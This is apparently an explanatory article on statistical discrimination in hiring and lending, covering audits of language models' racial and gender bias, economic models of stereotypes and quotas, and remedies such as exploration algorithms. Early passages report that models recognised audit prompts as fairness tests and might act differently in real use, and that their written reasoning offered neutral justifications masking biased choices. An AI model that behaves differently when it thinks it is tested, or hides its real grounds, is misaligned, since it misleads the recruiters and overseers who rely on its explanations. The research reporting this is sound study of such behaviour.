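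One reason is that models often fail to infer race from some cues. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of users whom the prompt described as Black, but at most 36% of those with Black names. Another is that some cues convey more than race. A dialect changes the wording of the whole request, and models responded to the complexity of the text as well as to race. None of these tasks involved hiring, and Tan and colleagues found that models could infer candidates' ethnicity from the languages listed on anonymised CVs. But the results help explain why labels and names might lead to different conclusions about the same model.

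In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests used names to signal race and gender. The researchers chose their main test in advance. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 planned contrasts between groups was significant. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one an earlier study found in decisions about charitable aid.

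Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, though the difference between the two effects was uncertain. When the four applications differed only in the names or only in a hobby, the models tied all four candidates every time. When asked an open-ended question about what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

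The short prompts that Vohra and Ravikiran used may also have affected their results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple hiring prompts that warned models against bias, and found little difference between groups. They then added a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications for these decisions, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed the bias.

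### Predicting who will be chosen and deciding who should be

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 697 scenarios, 150 of which concerned hiring. Each hiring scenario described two candidates with identical qualifications. One was white, and the other belonged to a different racial group and often differed in gender or age as well. In one version of the question, the model had to predict who was likely to get the position. In the other, it had to decide who should get it and was told to select one candidate.

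Many answers treated the candidates equally, even when the prompt required a choice. The table shows the hiring results when the white candidate was listed first.

| Model | Equal answers when predicting | White candidate's share of the other predictions | Equal answers when deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 96% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 100% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – | 56% |
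| GPT-OSS 120B | 10% | 53% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 76% | 65% |

Three of the models usually predicted that the white candidate would win. GPT-5.5 never predicted a difference between the candidates, but when told to decide, it picked one of them in 44% of scenarios.

To see what drove the decisions, Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order of the candidates. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a choice, it picked the white candidate about 84% of the time if that candidate was listed first and about 5% of the time if listed second. Either order alone would have suggested a strong racial preference. Averaged over both orders, the model picked the white candidate about 44% of the time, a slight lean against the white candidate. All six models favoured the candidate listed first and, averaged over both orders, leaned towards the candidate from the marginalised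 group.

The instruction to pick someone produced many of these choices. Without it, the share of equal answers across all single-place scenarios, including those about housing, rose from 22% to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 53% to 100% for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues also required a choice, but they randomised the order and found no significant effect of position. Their candidates differed in qualifications, so the models had other grounds for choosing.

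A prediction that the white candidate will be hired can be accurate because employers discriminate, so it doesn't show which candidate would do the job better. A recruiter who asks a model for an applicant's "probability of being hired" may therefore get a forecast of other people's prejudice, much as they would from a model trained on past hiring decisions. Hoffmann and colleagues used a prompt of this kind and acknowledge that the wording may have affected their scores.

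### Inference or trained preference

If a gap between two candidates with equal evidence comes from statistical discrimination, it should shrink as that evidence improves. The gap could instead come from a trained preference, a stable lean towards a group that does not depend on any estimate of ability. This preference would act like the penalty c in the formula for the mathematics forum, except that it could favour a group as well as count against it. Post-training could create it unintentionally, for example by rewarding the model for speaking up for particular groups.

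The advantages for women and Black candidates look more like a trained preference. They are larger when a CV includes work experience, whereas an advantage based on a high opinion of the group should be larger when there is less evidence about the candidate. Models have also favoured marginalised candidates over others with identical qualifications. This is the opposite of the racial bias of human employers, whose behaviour the training text presumably describes.

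A different inference, that a woman's record was harder to earn, could produce some of the same results. Her advantage should then grow with the strength of the record, as it does with skill. The experiments did not vary how hard a credential was to obtain, so this explanation and a trained preference may both be partly right.

The penalty for disabled candidates fits statistical discrimination better, because the base models already showed it and it is larger when evidence is missing. But among instruction-tuned models, the penalty is larger in occupations where more disabled people work, which fits less well because a model that judged suitability by who already does a job should penalise them less there. For gender, the base models' results did follow that sort of pattern. The base models' advantage for women was close to zero in the most male occupations and about 5% in the most female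 ones, which suggests that the models learned to associate jobs with gender from text about who does them.

A model's hiring decisions, like an employer's, cannot show on their own whether a gap between groups comes from beliefs or preferences. Asking the model what it expects of each group would help less than asking an employer, because the model's stated reasons may not drive its choices. A better test would copy the experiment in which Bohren, Haggag and colleagues told employers how each group had performed. Researchers could give a model the average performance of men and women in a job, along with increasingly detailed evidence about each candidate. A hiring gap between men and women that followed the stated averages and faded as the evidence accumulated would reflect statistical discrimination, and any gap that remained when the evidence was nearly complete would reflect a preference.

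## How decisions shape later data and people's choices

A hiring decision can affect people who never applied for the job. People who expect employers to turn them away have less reason to train, so employers' low opinion of their group can become accurate. Employers also learn how well people work only by hiring them, so a false opinion of a group they rarely hire can go uncorrected. Economists have modelled both processes, which need different remedies.

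### Beliefs that make themselves true

Fang and Moro describe how expectations come true in Arrow's 1973 model. Firms must pay for a test to learn whether a worker is skilled. Competition leaves firms with no profit, so the cost of testing comes out of skilled workers' pay. Suppose a skilled worker produces 10 and each test costs 1. If half of a group is skilled, a firm needs two tests on average to find one skilled worker, and can pay 8. If only one in five is skilled, it needs five tests and can pay 5. The lower wage gives people in that group less reason to acquire the skill, so few do. Fang and Moro object that unskilled workers would earn nothing in the skilled job, so it is unclear why any would take it.

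In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) held the wage fixed and let firms decide only who gets the better job. They thought this more realistic because unequal pay for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect. Before they meet an employer, workers decide whether to train. The employer sees each worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has trained.

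Suppose the better job pays 10 more than the alternative. People's training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 in both groups. Trained people pass the test with probability 0.9, and untrained people with probability 0.3. Firms hire anyone who is at least 50% likely to be skilled, which here means trained.

If firms believe that 60% of a group has trained, they expect 54% of the group to be trained and pass, and 12% to be untrained and pass. About 82% of those who pass are then trained, compared with 18% of those who fail, so firms hire everyone who passes. Training raises a person's chance of getting the job from 30% to 90%, which is worth 6. So everyone whose training costs less than 6 trains, and they make up 60% of the group, as firms believed.

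If firms believe instead that nobody in the group has trained, they attribute every passed test to luck and hire no one from the group. Training then takes time or money and doesn't help anyone get hired, so nobody trains, and this belief is correct too.

| Share of the group that firms believe has trained | Whom they hire | Value of training | Share who then train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Nobody | 0 | 0% |
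| 25% to 87.5% | Everyone who passes | 6 | 60% |
| Above 87.5% | Everyone | 0 | 0% |

Only two beliefs, 60% and zero, produce the behaviour they predict. One could end up applied to Blue people and the other to Green people, even though both groups have the same training costs and take the same test.

A model trained on complete records would make calibrated predictions for both groups. It would give Blue applicants who pass the test an 82% chance of being skilled, Blue applicants who fail it an 18% chance, and all Green applicants a 0% chance. Telling employers the true averages would change nothing here, although it changed offers in the experiment by Bohren, Haggag and colleagues. Coate and Loury add that an observer who attributed the gap to Green people's inherent limitations would be wrong, because firms' behaviour produces it.

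Almost everyone would be better off if Green people trained as often as Blue people. Blue people, 60% of whom train, gain an average of 4.8 after paying for training, while Green people, none of whom train, gain nothing. Firms would have more skilled applicants, and Blue people would lose nothing. But no single firm can bring this about, because workers decide whether to train before they know which firm will consider them. One firm's more generous policy toward Green people would hardly affect that decision, and the Green people it hired in the meantime would all be untrained.

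Fang and Moro describe a later model, by Moro and Norman, in which the groups' interests do conflict. Firms need both skilled and unskilled labour, and competition sets wages. When more Blue people train, skilled labour becomes less scarce and Green people have less reason to train. The groups can then specialise in different jobs, and the favoured group may benefit from the other's disadvantage.

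Coate and Loury also consider requiring firms to treat applicants with the same test result equally. If Green people were a tenth of applicants, 78% of those who passed would be trained, so firms would hire everyone who passed. Green people would then have the same reason to train as Blue people. They set this policy aside because a regulator can rarely see all the information an employer uses. That information is easier to see with a hiring model, because its inputs can be recorded. But if those inputs include an address or a school, the model can partly recover group membership and bring back the unequal standard.

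### Quotas and the incentive to train

Affirmative action in Coate and Loury's model is a quota that requires firms to give the better job to the same share of each group, however they choose the individuals. In the example, firms hire 66% of Blue people, so they must now hire 66% of Green people too. Suppose Green people are a small minority, so that hiring more of them costs firms less than turning away Blue people who passed.

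The effect depends on how firms fill the Green places. If firms are certain that no Green applicant has trained, they might choose at random. Trained and untrained people would then have the same 66% chance of getting a place, so training would still be worth nothing and nobody would train.

But if firms take the Green applicants who pass and fill the remaining places from those who fail, a trained person has a 95% chance of being hired and an untrained person has a 66% chance. Training is now worth 2.9, so 29% of Green people train. This is above the 25% at which firms would hire Green applicants who pass even without a quota. The government could end the quota at that point, and 60% of the next generation of Green people would train. If the quota stayed, the share would settle at about 57%, because firms would keep hiring a few people who failed.

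Coate and Loury also show how a quota can reduce training. The following numbers fit one of their examples, in which the test has three results. Trained people pass 70% of the time, untrained people fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The job pays 9, training costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 10, and firms want someone who is at least 75% likely to be trained.

Firms start out hiring Blue people with unclear results but not Green people with the same results. Both policies are self-confirming. In the Blue group, 72% of people train, and someone with an unclear result has a 79% chance of being trained. In the Green group, 63% train, and that chance is 72%. The government then imposes a quota in a market where Green people make up 5% of applicants.

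| | Blue | Green, before the quota | Green, under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job if trained | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance of the job if untrained | 20% | 0% | 69% |
| Share who train | 72% | 63% | 28% |
| Share who get the job | 78% | 44% | 78% |

To meet the quota, firms hire every Green applicant who passes or gets an unclear result, and some who fail. Untrained people now have a reasonable chance of getting the job, so fewer people train, and firms have to hire more of those who fail. This continues until only 28% of Green people train. Coate and Loury call the result a patronising equilibrium. The quota gives many more Green people the better job, but it makes employers' low opinion of the group more accurate. If the government lifts the quota, firms go back to hiring only Green applicants who pass, and the share who get the job falls back to 44%.

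Coate and Loury prove that a quota will remove the stereotype if a higher standard always reduces the share of a group that gets the job, even after people adjust their training. Equal shares then require equal standards, which give both groups the same reason to train. The condition fails in the example with three results, where firms can hire 78% of a group either with a moderate standard and many trained people or with a very low standard and few. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect a quota to work when the test is a poor measure of who has trained, or when the average worker would find training a poor investment even with the strongest incentives.

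A modest quota can also widen a skill gap that stereotypes did not cause. If worse schools make training more expensive for Green people, fewer of them train even when firms judge everyone correctly. Slightly lowering the standard for Green people then leads fewer of them to train if the standard was already low, but more of them to train if it was so high that many had given up. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for their advancement would be more reliable than making employers promote them. Fang and Moro describe a companion paper in which employers are also prejudiced. In that paper, raising targets gradually is more likely to remove disparities than demanding equal shares immediately.

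These conclusions depend on details of the model. In Moro and Norman's version, where competition sets wages, a quota can leave the group it is meant to help worse off. The quota puts more Blue people in the simple job than firms would choose. Firms then pay Green people in that job less than they produce and pay Blue people more than they produce.

Echenique and Li (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, reach a result more favourable to quotas. An employer promotes one of two workers, Michael or Wendy, and finding out who has been more productive takes attention. If the employer expects only Michael to work hard, it can save attention by promoting him unless Wendy is clearly better. In a numerical example, he gets the promotion 98% of the time when he is more productive, 74% of the time when they are equal and 9% of the time when she is more productive. Hard work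 then improves his chances more than hers, so at some levels of required effort he works hard and she doesn't. A quota that gives both the same chance of promotion removes this outcome without creating a patronising one.

In Echenique and Li's model, unlike in Arrow's, the employer may prefer the discriminatory outcome, because otherwise neither worker would make an effort. This outcome can occur only when evaluating workers is moderately difficult, so making evaluation easier can create discrimination.

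A laboratory test of Coate and Loury's theory by Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) gives some support to the optimistic case, in which affirmative action removes the stereotype. They easily reproduced most features of that outcome, but their results diverged from the theory where it predicted a patronising equilibrium. A laboratory game leaves out much of what influences people's decisions to train, which they often make years before they look for work.

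### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

In Coate and Loury's model, employers know how skilled each group is, but in practice employers and lenders usually see outcomes only for the people they select. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Some common ways of filling in missing outcomes make the problem worse. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes hiring algorithms that predict whether a recruiter would interview someone, and others that count every applicant who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Both treat the recruiter's decision as if it were evidence about the applicant, so the training data include the recruiter's mistakes.

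Leaving rejected applicants out of the data avoids this problem but does not supply the missing outcomes. Suppose Blue and Green people both have an average skill of 60, with a standard deviation of 10. An employer has hired 400 Blue people, who averaged 60, and 16 Green people, who happened to average 57. If it has no other information and always hires from the group with the higher average, it will hire no more Green people, and its estimate of their average skill will stay at 57. If the 16 had averaged 63 instead, the employer would have hired more Green people and its estimate would have fallen towards 60.

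The low estimate is false, so new evidence would also correct it. In the Coate and Loury example, however, a firm that hired some Green people as an experiment would find that they were indeed untrained.

### A bandit model of hiring

Bandit problems, named after slot machines, involve choosing between using what one knows and trying to learn more. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is called exploitation, and trying others to learn about them is called exploration. A gambler who only exploits may never discover the best machine.

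*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, by Junpei Komiyama and Shunya Noda, models a labour market in which firms arrive one after another and each hires one person from a new set of applicants. The firms share data on everyone hired so far. Each firm fits a separate regression of skill on observable characteristics for each group, because the same reference letter or exam mark may mean different things in different groups. It then hires the applicant with the highest predicted skill.

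No firm has a reason to hire an applicant who looks weaker just to learn more about that applicant's group, because it would bear the loss from a bad hire while later firms gained most of the information. If early data happen to underrate the minority, even a very able minority applicant rarely looks like the best candidate, so firms hire few minority applicants and the error can last. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation.

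Regret is the total skill that firms lose compared with always hiring the best candidate the observable characteristics could identify. When the groups are the same size, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so 100 times as many hires bring only about 10 times the loss, and the average loss per hire shrinks toward zero. This happens because applicants vary enough that someone from an underrated group will sometimes still look best, and hiring that person produces new data. When one group is smaller, its applicants look best less often. Expected regret then grows about as fast as the number of hires, so the average loss does not shrink toward zero. Even a slight imbalance frequently leads firms to underestimate the minority group permanently.

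One remedy is a subsidy based on an upper confidence bound, which ranks candidates by how good they might plausibly be. In the example, the 16 Green recruits' average of 57 has a standard error of 2.5, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 61.9. For the 400 Blue recruits it is 61.0, so an employer who went by these upper limits would hire a Green applicant next. If Green recruits really average 57, their limit would fall below the Blue one after about nine more hires. If they average 60, the new data would tend to raise the estimate.

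Komiyama and Noda's subsidy pays firms to follow this ranking and shrinks as data accumulate. Regret and the total cost of the subsidy then grow only with the square root of the number of hires, even when the groups differ in size. They also propose a hybrid scheme that ends the subsidy once the data are rich enough for firms to keep learning through ordinary hiring. Under this scheme, regret grows no faster, and the total cost hardly grows with the number of firms.

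The other remedy is the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that companies such as Amazon and Facebook later adopted. It requires employers to include at least one minority candidate among the finalists they interview. The interview may reveal something about that candidate that the written application did not. But the rule can also take an interview from a stronger majority candidate, so Komiyama and Noda favour using it temporarily. Onuchic cites another model in which such rules can backfire if employers' evaluations of minority candidates are noisier.

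A temporary policy has to last long enough to change beliefs. Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment in which the benefits of affirmative action soon disappeared if it ended too early. Li and colleagues cite field research in which temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation. Such gains could come from better information about minority workers or from more minority workers getting training, so either kind of feedback could explain them.

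Other research examines whether employers fall into such traps in practice. Onuchic describes a labour market experiment by Lepage in which employers formed biased beliefs from their experience with earlier workers. Benson and Lepage studied the records of a large American retailer, where some managers also seem to have formed biased beliefs about racial groups from their experience with the people they hired.

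### Learning from successes, failures and ratings

How long an early disadvantage lasts also depends on the kind of event that reveals ability. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) in which a firm can assign a task to only one of two workers at a time. Each worker is either good or bad at the task, and the firm thinks worker A is very slightly more likely to be good than worker B.

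In some jobs, employers learn about workers mainly from their successes. A good researcher will eventually make a discovery, and a bad one never will. A firm that thinks researcher A is slightly more promising than researcher B tries A first, and its opinion of A falls with each day that passes without a discovery. Because the initial gap was tiny, the firm soon considers the two equally promising and treats them alike from then on.

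In other jobs, the informative events are failures. A bad pilot will eventually make a serious mistake, while a good one won't. The firm again starts with A, but now its opinion of A rises with each uneventful day, so A keeps the job unless something goes wrong. If each worker has about a 50% chance of being good, about half the time A never fails and B never gets a turn, even though the firm's initial opinions of the two differed negligibly.

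The firm loses nothing by behaving this way, given how it learns, so competition would not stop it. But it would prefer to learn from successes if it could choose. Lending resembles the pilot's job because a lender learns more from a default than from another on-time payment. A lender with a fixed number of loans to make might therefore keep renewing credit for familiar borrowers and learn little about equally reliable newcomers.

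Online ratings can become less reliable for one group of sellers even when the platform rates all sellers by the same rule. In a model by Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), which Onuchic also reviews, the platform relies on buyers' reports about sellers they have dealt with. If buyers avoid one group's sellers, even those with good ratings, the platform collects less information about them. A good rating then becomes weaker evidence of quality for that group, which gives later buyers a reason to avoid its sellers too.

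### An experiment with CV screening

Li and colleagues tested whether exploration would help in actual recruitment, using 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their applications alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires.

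The researchers built two algorithms to choose whom to interview, and trained both on the outcomes of people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. A standard supervised model ranked later applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other algorithm started from the same prediction and added an exploration bonus:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty term is larger for people whose education, work history or demographic characteristics are unusual in the training data. Both algorithms updated their data after every 100 applicants, but only the second factored the value of learning into its choices.

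The table compares their choices in 2018 and 2019 with those of the company's recruiters. Each method selected the same number of people.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

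Both algorithms were much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The supervised model selected fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did, while the exploring algorithm selected more than twice as many. The exploring algorithm produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the supervised model. Its success rate suggests that many people the recruiters passed over already met the company's standards. If the main problem had been that few of the unfamiliar applicants had trained, the exploring algorithm would have found fewer people to hire.

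The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues inferred these applicants' outcomes from those of similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimates would be too high if recruiters had rejected weak candidates for reasons missing from the data. But recruiters never met the applicants and used a standardised online form, so they saw little that the researchers did not.

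The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so strict and lenient recruiters could be compared fairly. If recruiters were good at spotting weak candidates, the stricter ones should have picked people who did better at interview, but they didn't. Among applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter, those the exploring algorithm rated highly were more likely to be hired, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic, than those it rated poorly.

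A comparison of people with known outcomes supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues had the exploring algorithm and a model of the recruiters' preferences each pick half of the people who were interviewed. Of those whom only the exploring algorithm picked, 17% were hired, compared with 6% of those whom only the recruiter model picked. When the exploring and supervised algorithms disagreed, their choices did about equally well.

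The test may overstate how many Black and Hispanic applicants the exploring algorithm would select in live use. The algorithm could learn only from applicants it selected whom the company had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, it learned from only those five. Its estimates for theatre graduates therefore stayed uncertain for longer than they would in live use, and it kept giving them a large bonus. On average, Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses than others. But the company interviewed about 6% of applicants, and a small bonus can move many people above such a high cutoff.

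The label is also the company's hiring decision, so the algorithms learned whom its managers would accept, along with any bias those managers had. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of recruits. Among those recruits, the algorithms' scores were more closely related to later success than those of a model trained to imitate recruiters, but the evidence is noisy.

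Both algorithms in the main comparison used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs. When the researchers removed these inputs, the exploring algorithm still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. Removing them mainly led it to choose more Asian and fewer white applicants. Its bonuses depend on everything unusual about an application, so it can explore without reserving places for any group. The bonuses shrink as data accumulate, and Li and colleagues note that the resulting gains in diversity would not last if minority applicants turned out to be weaker.

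## What reduces the errors and what each remedy costs

Exploration helps an employer learn about people it rarely hires, and a better label brings the model's target closer to the trait. Neither removes shrinkage, which occurs even when an employer's beliefs are correct and its records are accurate. Other remedies change the information the model has about each person, how it weighs that information, or how the employer uses the prediction. Nearly all of them help some atypical people but harm others.

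### Leaving out the group

In the aptitude test example, mean skill is 60 for Blue applicants and 50 for Green applicants. Skill within each group and the noise in the test both have a standard deviation of 10, and the groups are the same size. If the employer can use only the test score, it has to treat everyone as a member of one population with a mean of 55. Skill varies more in this combined population because the group means differ, so its variance is 125 rather than 100. The score's reliability is then 125/225, or 0.556, and the best straight-line estimate is

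q̂ = 55 + 0.556(y − 55)

The table gives the average estimate at each level of skill, with the expected error in brackets.

| True skill | Blue, group used | Green, group used | Either group, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 (+10) | 45 (+5) | 46.7 (+6.7) |
| 50 | 55 (+5) | 50 (0) | 52.2 (+2.2) |
| 60 | 60 (0) | 55 (−5) | 57.8 (−2.2) |
| 70 | 65 (−5) | 60 (−10) | 63.3 (−6.7) |
| 80 | 70 (−10) | 65 (−15) | 68.9 (−11.1) |

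Able Green applicants gain most from the change. The employer still underrates those with a skill of 70, but by 6.7 points instead of 10. Able Blue applicants lose, because the employer now underrates them by more than before. The employer overrates applicants with a skill of 40 in both groups, and the change reduces this undeserved advantage for Blue applicants but slightly increases it for Green applicants.

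The average squared error rises from 50 to 55.6 in both groups. The employer now underrates Blue applicants by 2.2 points on average and overrates Green applicants by the same amount. If it set pay equal to estimated skill, it would discriminate against the Blue group under Aigner and Cain's group-average standard.

If the employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 60, all applicants now need a score of 64. Previously, Blue applicants needed 60 and Green applicants needed 70. The share of qualified Green applicants it hires rises from 33% to 54%, while the share of qualified Blue applicants falls from 75% to 63%. A gap remains, even though equally skilled people are treated the same, because a larger share of qualified Blue applicants are well above the minimum skill of 60 and so reach the required score.

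The employer stops treating equally skilled people equally when it adds a feature that partly reveals group membership, such as the address. *Race-Aware Algorithms* notes that discarding demographic information also makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse, as with the teachers' biased letters. But according to IZA World of Labor (2021), a website on labour research, some governments have outlawed the use of gender, age or ethnicity in models that predict who will stay unemployed.

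### Removing what a feature reveals about the group

A regulator can also ban the proxies. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination*, describe American states that forbid insurers to use credit scores or postal codes. They think such bans can stop a person from deliberately picking a proxy, but won't stop a model with many features from using slightly less accurate substitutes.

A stricter rule lists which data a company may use instead of which it may not. Under the Affordable Care Act, American health insurers can set prices using only the number of people insured, where they live, their age and whether they smoke. Prince and Schwarcz accept that a short list like this gives machine learning almost no advantage over older methods. Such a list also hurts anyone whose unlisted features would have set them apart from the average.

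Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose keeping the contentious features but removing the part of their weight that comes from group membership. The developer fits the earlier linear model with both inputs, a + βx + δG, so that the feature's weight β does not absorb the group gap. When making predictions, the developer keeps β but replaces each person's G with the population average.

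In the example with the score and the address, the full model gives the address no weight and subtracts 5 points for being Green. Averaging its estimates over the two groups subtracts 2.5 points from everyone instead. People with a skill of 70 then get an average estimate of 62.5, regardless of group or address. Under the group-blind model, their average was 61.7 in the east and 64.4 in the west. Able people in the west lose, while those in the east gain, including Blue people whose estimates had been lowered because they had Green neighbours. The average squared error rises from 53.7 to 56.3.

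*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) works through the method with an invented group of 100 defendants, half of them Black and half white. The model predicts who will fail to appear in court. Eight in ten of the Black defendants have a criminal record, compared with three in ten of the white ones. With race in the model, a record adds 54 percentage points to the predicted risk, and being Black adds 33. Without race, the weight of a record rises to 71 points. These are the predicted risks:

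| Defendant | Race used | Race left out | Pope and Sydnor's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| White, record | 58% | 82% | 74% |
| Black, no record | 37% | 11% | 20% |
| Black, record | 91% | 82% | 74% |

Compared with leaving race out, the method narrows the gap between the groups' average predictions from 35 points to 27. It does this by reducing the penalty for a record, so only defendants with a record gain, whether they are white or Black. Black defendants without a record do worse than when race is left out, because a clean record no longer makes them look more likely to be white.

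The researchers also tried Pope and Sydnor's method on the records of 264,379 Black and white men released before trial in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They simulated releasing the half of these men with the lowest predicted risk. Black men made up 76% of the sample, but 63.6% of those released when the model used race, 69.5% when it left race out and 70.4% with the method. The researchers calculate that using the method instead of just leaving race out would have meant releasing about 3,500 more Black defendants citywide. The share of released defendants who failed to appear was lowest when the model used race and highest with the method.

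Most of the change came from leaving race out, and the method added less than a percentage point. The models had only about a dozen inputs, and removing race barely changed the weights on the others. Being ten years older, for example, lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points with race in the model and 2.8 points without it. The method might matter more in a model with hundreds of features, but each feature's own weight would then be harder to estimate.

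Pope and Sydnor illustrated their proposal with data from the US system for identifying newly unemployed people likely to use up their benefits. According to IZA World of Labor's *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, Kentucky uses such predictions to score each person from 1 to 20. It calls the highest-risk 5% to mandatory training first, then the next 5%, and so on until the money runs out. A feature that is a proxy for race or age can therefore determine who gets called. Pope and Sydnor report that their method can eliminate such proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than a ban on contentious features would.

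The method corrects only some kinds of bias. If supervisors rate every Green recruit 5 points too low, the group's weight absorbs the error, and averaging removes it from the ranking. But if the test understates Green applicants' skill, the method doesn't correct their scores, because it treats a given score the same way for everyone. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* suggests a variant for cases where the data on one group are untrustworthy, such as arrest records shaped by biased policing. The developer fits the model only to data on white people and applies its weights to everyone. In the New York simulation, this gave almost the same Black share of those released, 70.3%.

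Both versions require the developer to collect data on race. Prince and Schwarcz point out that a company may be more tempted to use race deliberately once it learns how well race predicts the outcome. They also doubt that regulators have the expertise to check that a company has applied the method correctly to a complex model.

### Collecting better evidence

Better evidence about individuals reduces shrinkage toward the group average. When an employer who knows everyone's group uses four independent tests instead of one, the share of qualified applicants hired rises from 75% to 85% for Blue and from 33% to 64% for Green. Applicants whose skill is below their group's average lose out, because their estimates are no longer raised as much. For example, a Blue applicant with a skill of 40 gets an average estimate of 44 instead of 50.

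Employers and regulators have nevertheless worried that tests reduce minority hiring, because minority applicants often score lower. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) examined this at an American retail chain with 1,363 stores. Until June 1999, applicants filled in a short paper form, and store managers interviewed and hired people informally. Over the next year, the chain installed computer kiosks that gave applicants a 100-item personality test, mainly measuring conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion. Managers received each applicant's score, coded red for the lowest quarter, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. They still interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire, but they hired fewer than 1% of those marked red.

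Stores received the kiosks at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare stores that had just switched with stores that had not. The test raised the median time people stayed in the job by 10%, from a base of roughly three months, and slightly reduced firing for misconduct or poor work. Minority applicants scored significantly lower on the test. If managers had previously hired without regard to the traits it measured, minority hiring should have fallen by about 10 to 25%, but it did not measurably change.

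They conclude that managers had in effect statistically discriminated before the test. If managers already expected less of minority applicants on average, the group's lower scores gave them no new information about it. The test helped managers choose better within each group, so minority applicants with high scores gained and those with low scores lost, with little effect on the total number of minority hires. The same pattern could arise if managers had judged the tested traits in interviews without considering race.

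The gains were about equally large among minority recruits and other recruits. If managers had kept minority hiring steady by accepting lower scores from minority applicants, the new minority recruits should have improved less than the others. However, the evidence comes from one chain with short-lived, low-paid jobs, and productivity is measured mostly by how long people stayed. Scarborough also worked for Unicru, the company that supplied the kiosks.

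Making a test more accurate has a different effect from raising the standard for passing it. In the Blue and Green example, an employer who accepts everyone with an estimate of at least 60 hires 16 Green applicants for every 100 Blue ones. Raising the bar to 65 cuts that to 7, while raising the reliability of the evidence from 0.5 to 0.8 increases it to 26. Autor and Scarborough use this distinction to explain why their result differs from that of a 1993 study by Joshua Angrist, which found that minority enlistment fell by more than white enlistment when the American military raised its minimum test score.

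Better evidence costs money and reduces privacy. Prince and Schwarcz warn that more data about individuals may also help a model infer race more accurately, if race is still predictive. When employers have false beliefs about groups, moderately better evidence can widen the pay gap, as in an example by Escudé and colleagues.

### Hiding information about individuals

Some laws withhold a fact that would count against a person. "Ban the box" laws in the United States stop employers from asking about criminal records on the initial application form, to help people with convictions find work. But an employer who can't see records may judge applicants by how common records are in each applicant's group.

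The earlier example of background checks shows who would gain and who would lose. The employer accepts only people with less than a 20% chance of having a record. Among applicants, 25% of Black people and 10% of white people have one. Suppose the employer is choosing whom to interview from 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants.

| Applicants | Interviewed if records are visible | Interviewed if records are hidden |
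|---|---|---|
| Black, no record | 750 of 750 | 0 of 750 |
| Black, record | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| White, no record | 900 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| White, record | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The law helps only white people with a record and harms Black people without one. Real employers are unlikely to use such a clear-cut rule, so the effect should be smaller. Many employers also check records later, so an interview may not lead to a job.

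Prince and Schwarcz cite work by Agan and Starr and by Doleac and Hansen on ban-the-box laws, which restrict when employers can ask about criminal records. Both pairs of researchers were concerned that employers would instead assume Black applicants were more likely to have a record, which would widen racial gaps in hiring. Economists have since disagreed about how the laws affected Black men's employment.

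The result depends heavily on how common employers believe criminal records are. If only 15% of the Black applicants in the example had a record and the employer knew it, hiding records would get everyone an interview, including the people the law was meant to help. If the employer wrongly believed the figure was 25%, it would still reject all 1,000. Escudé and colleagues cite Agan and Starr's study as evidence that employers misjudge racial differences in criminal records.

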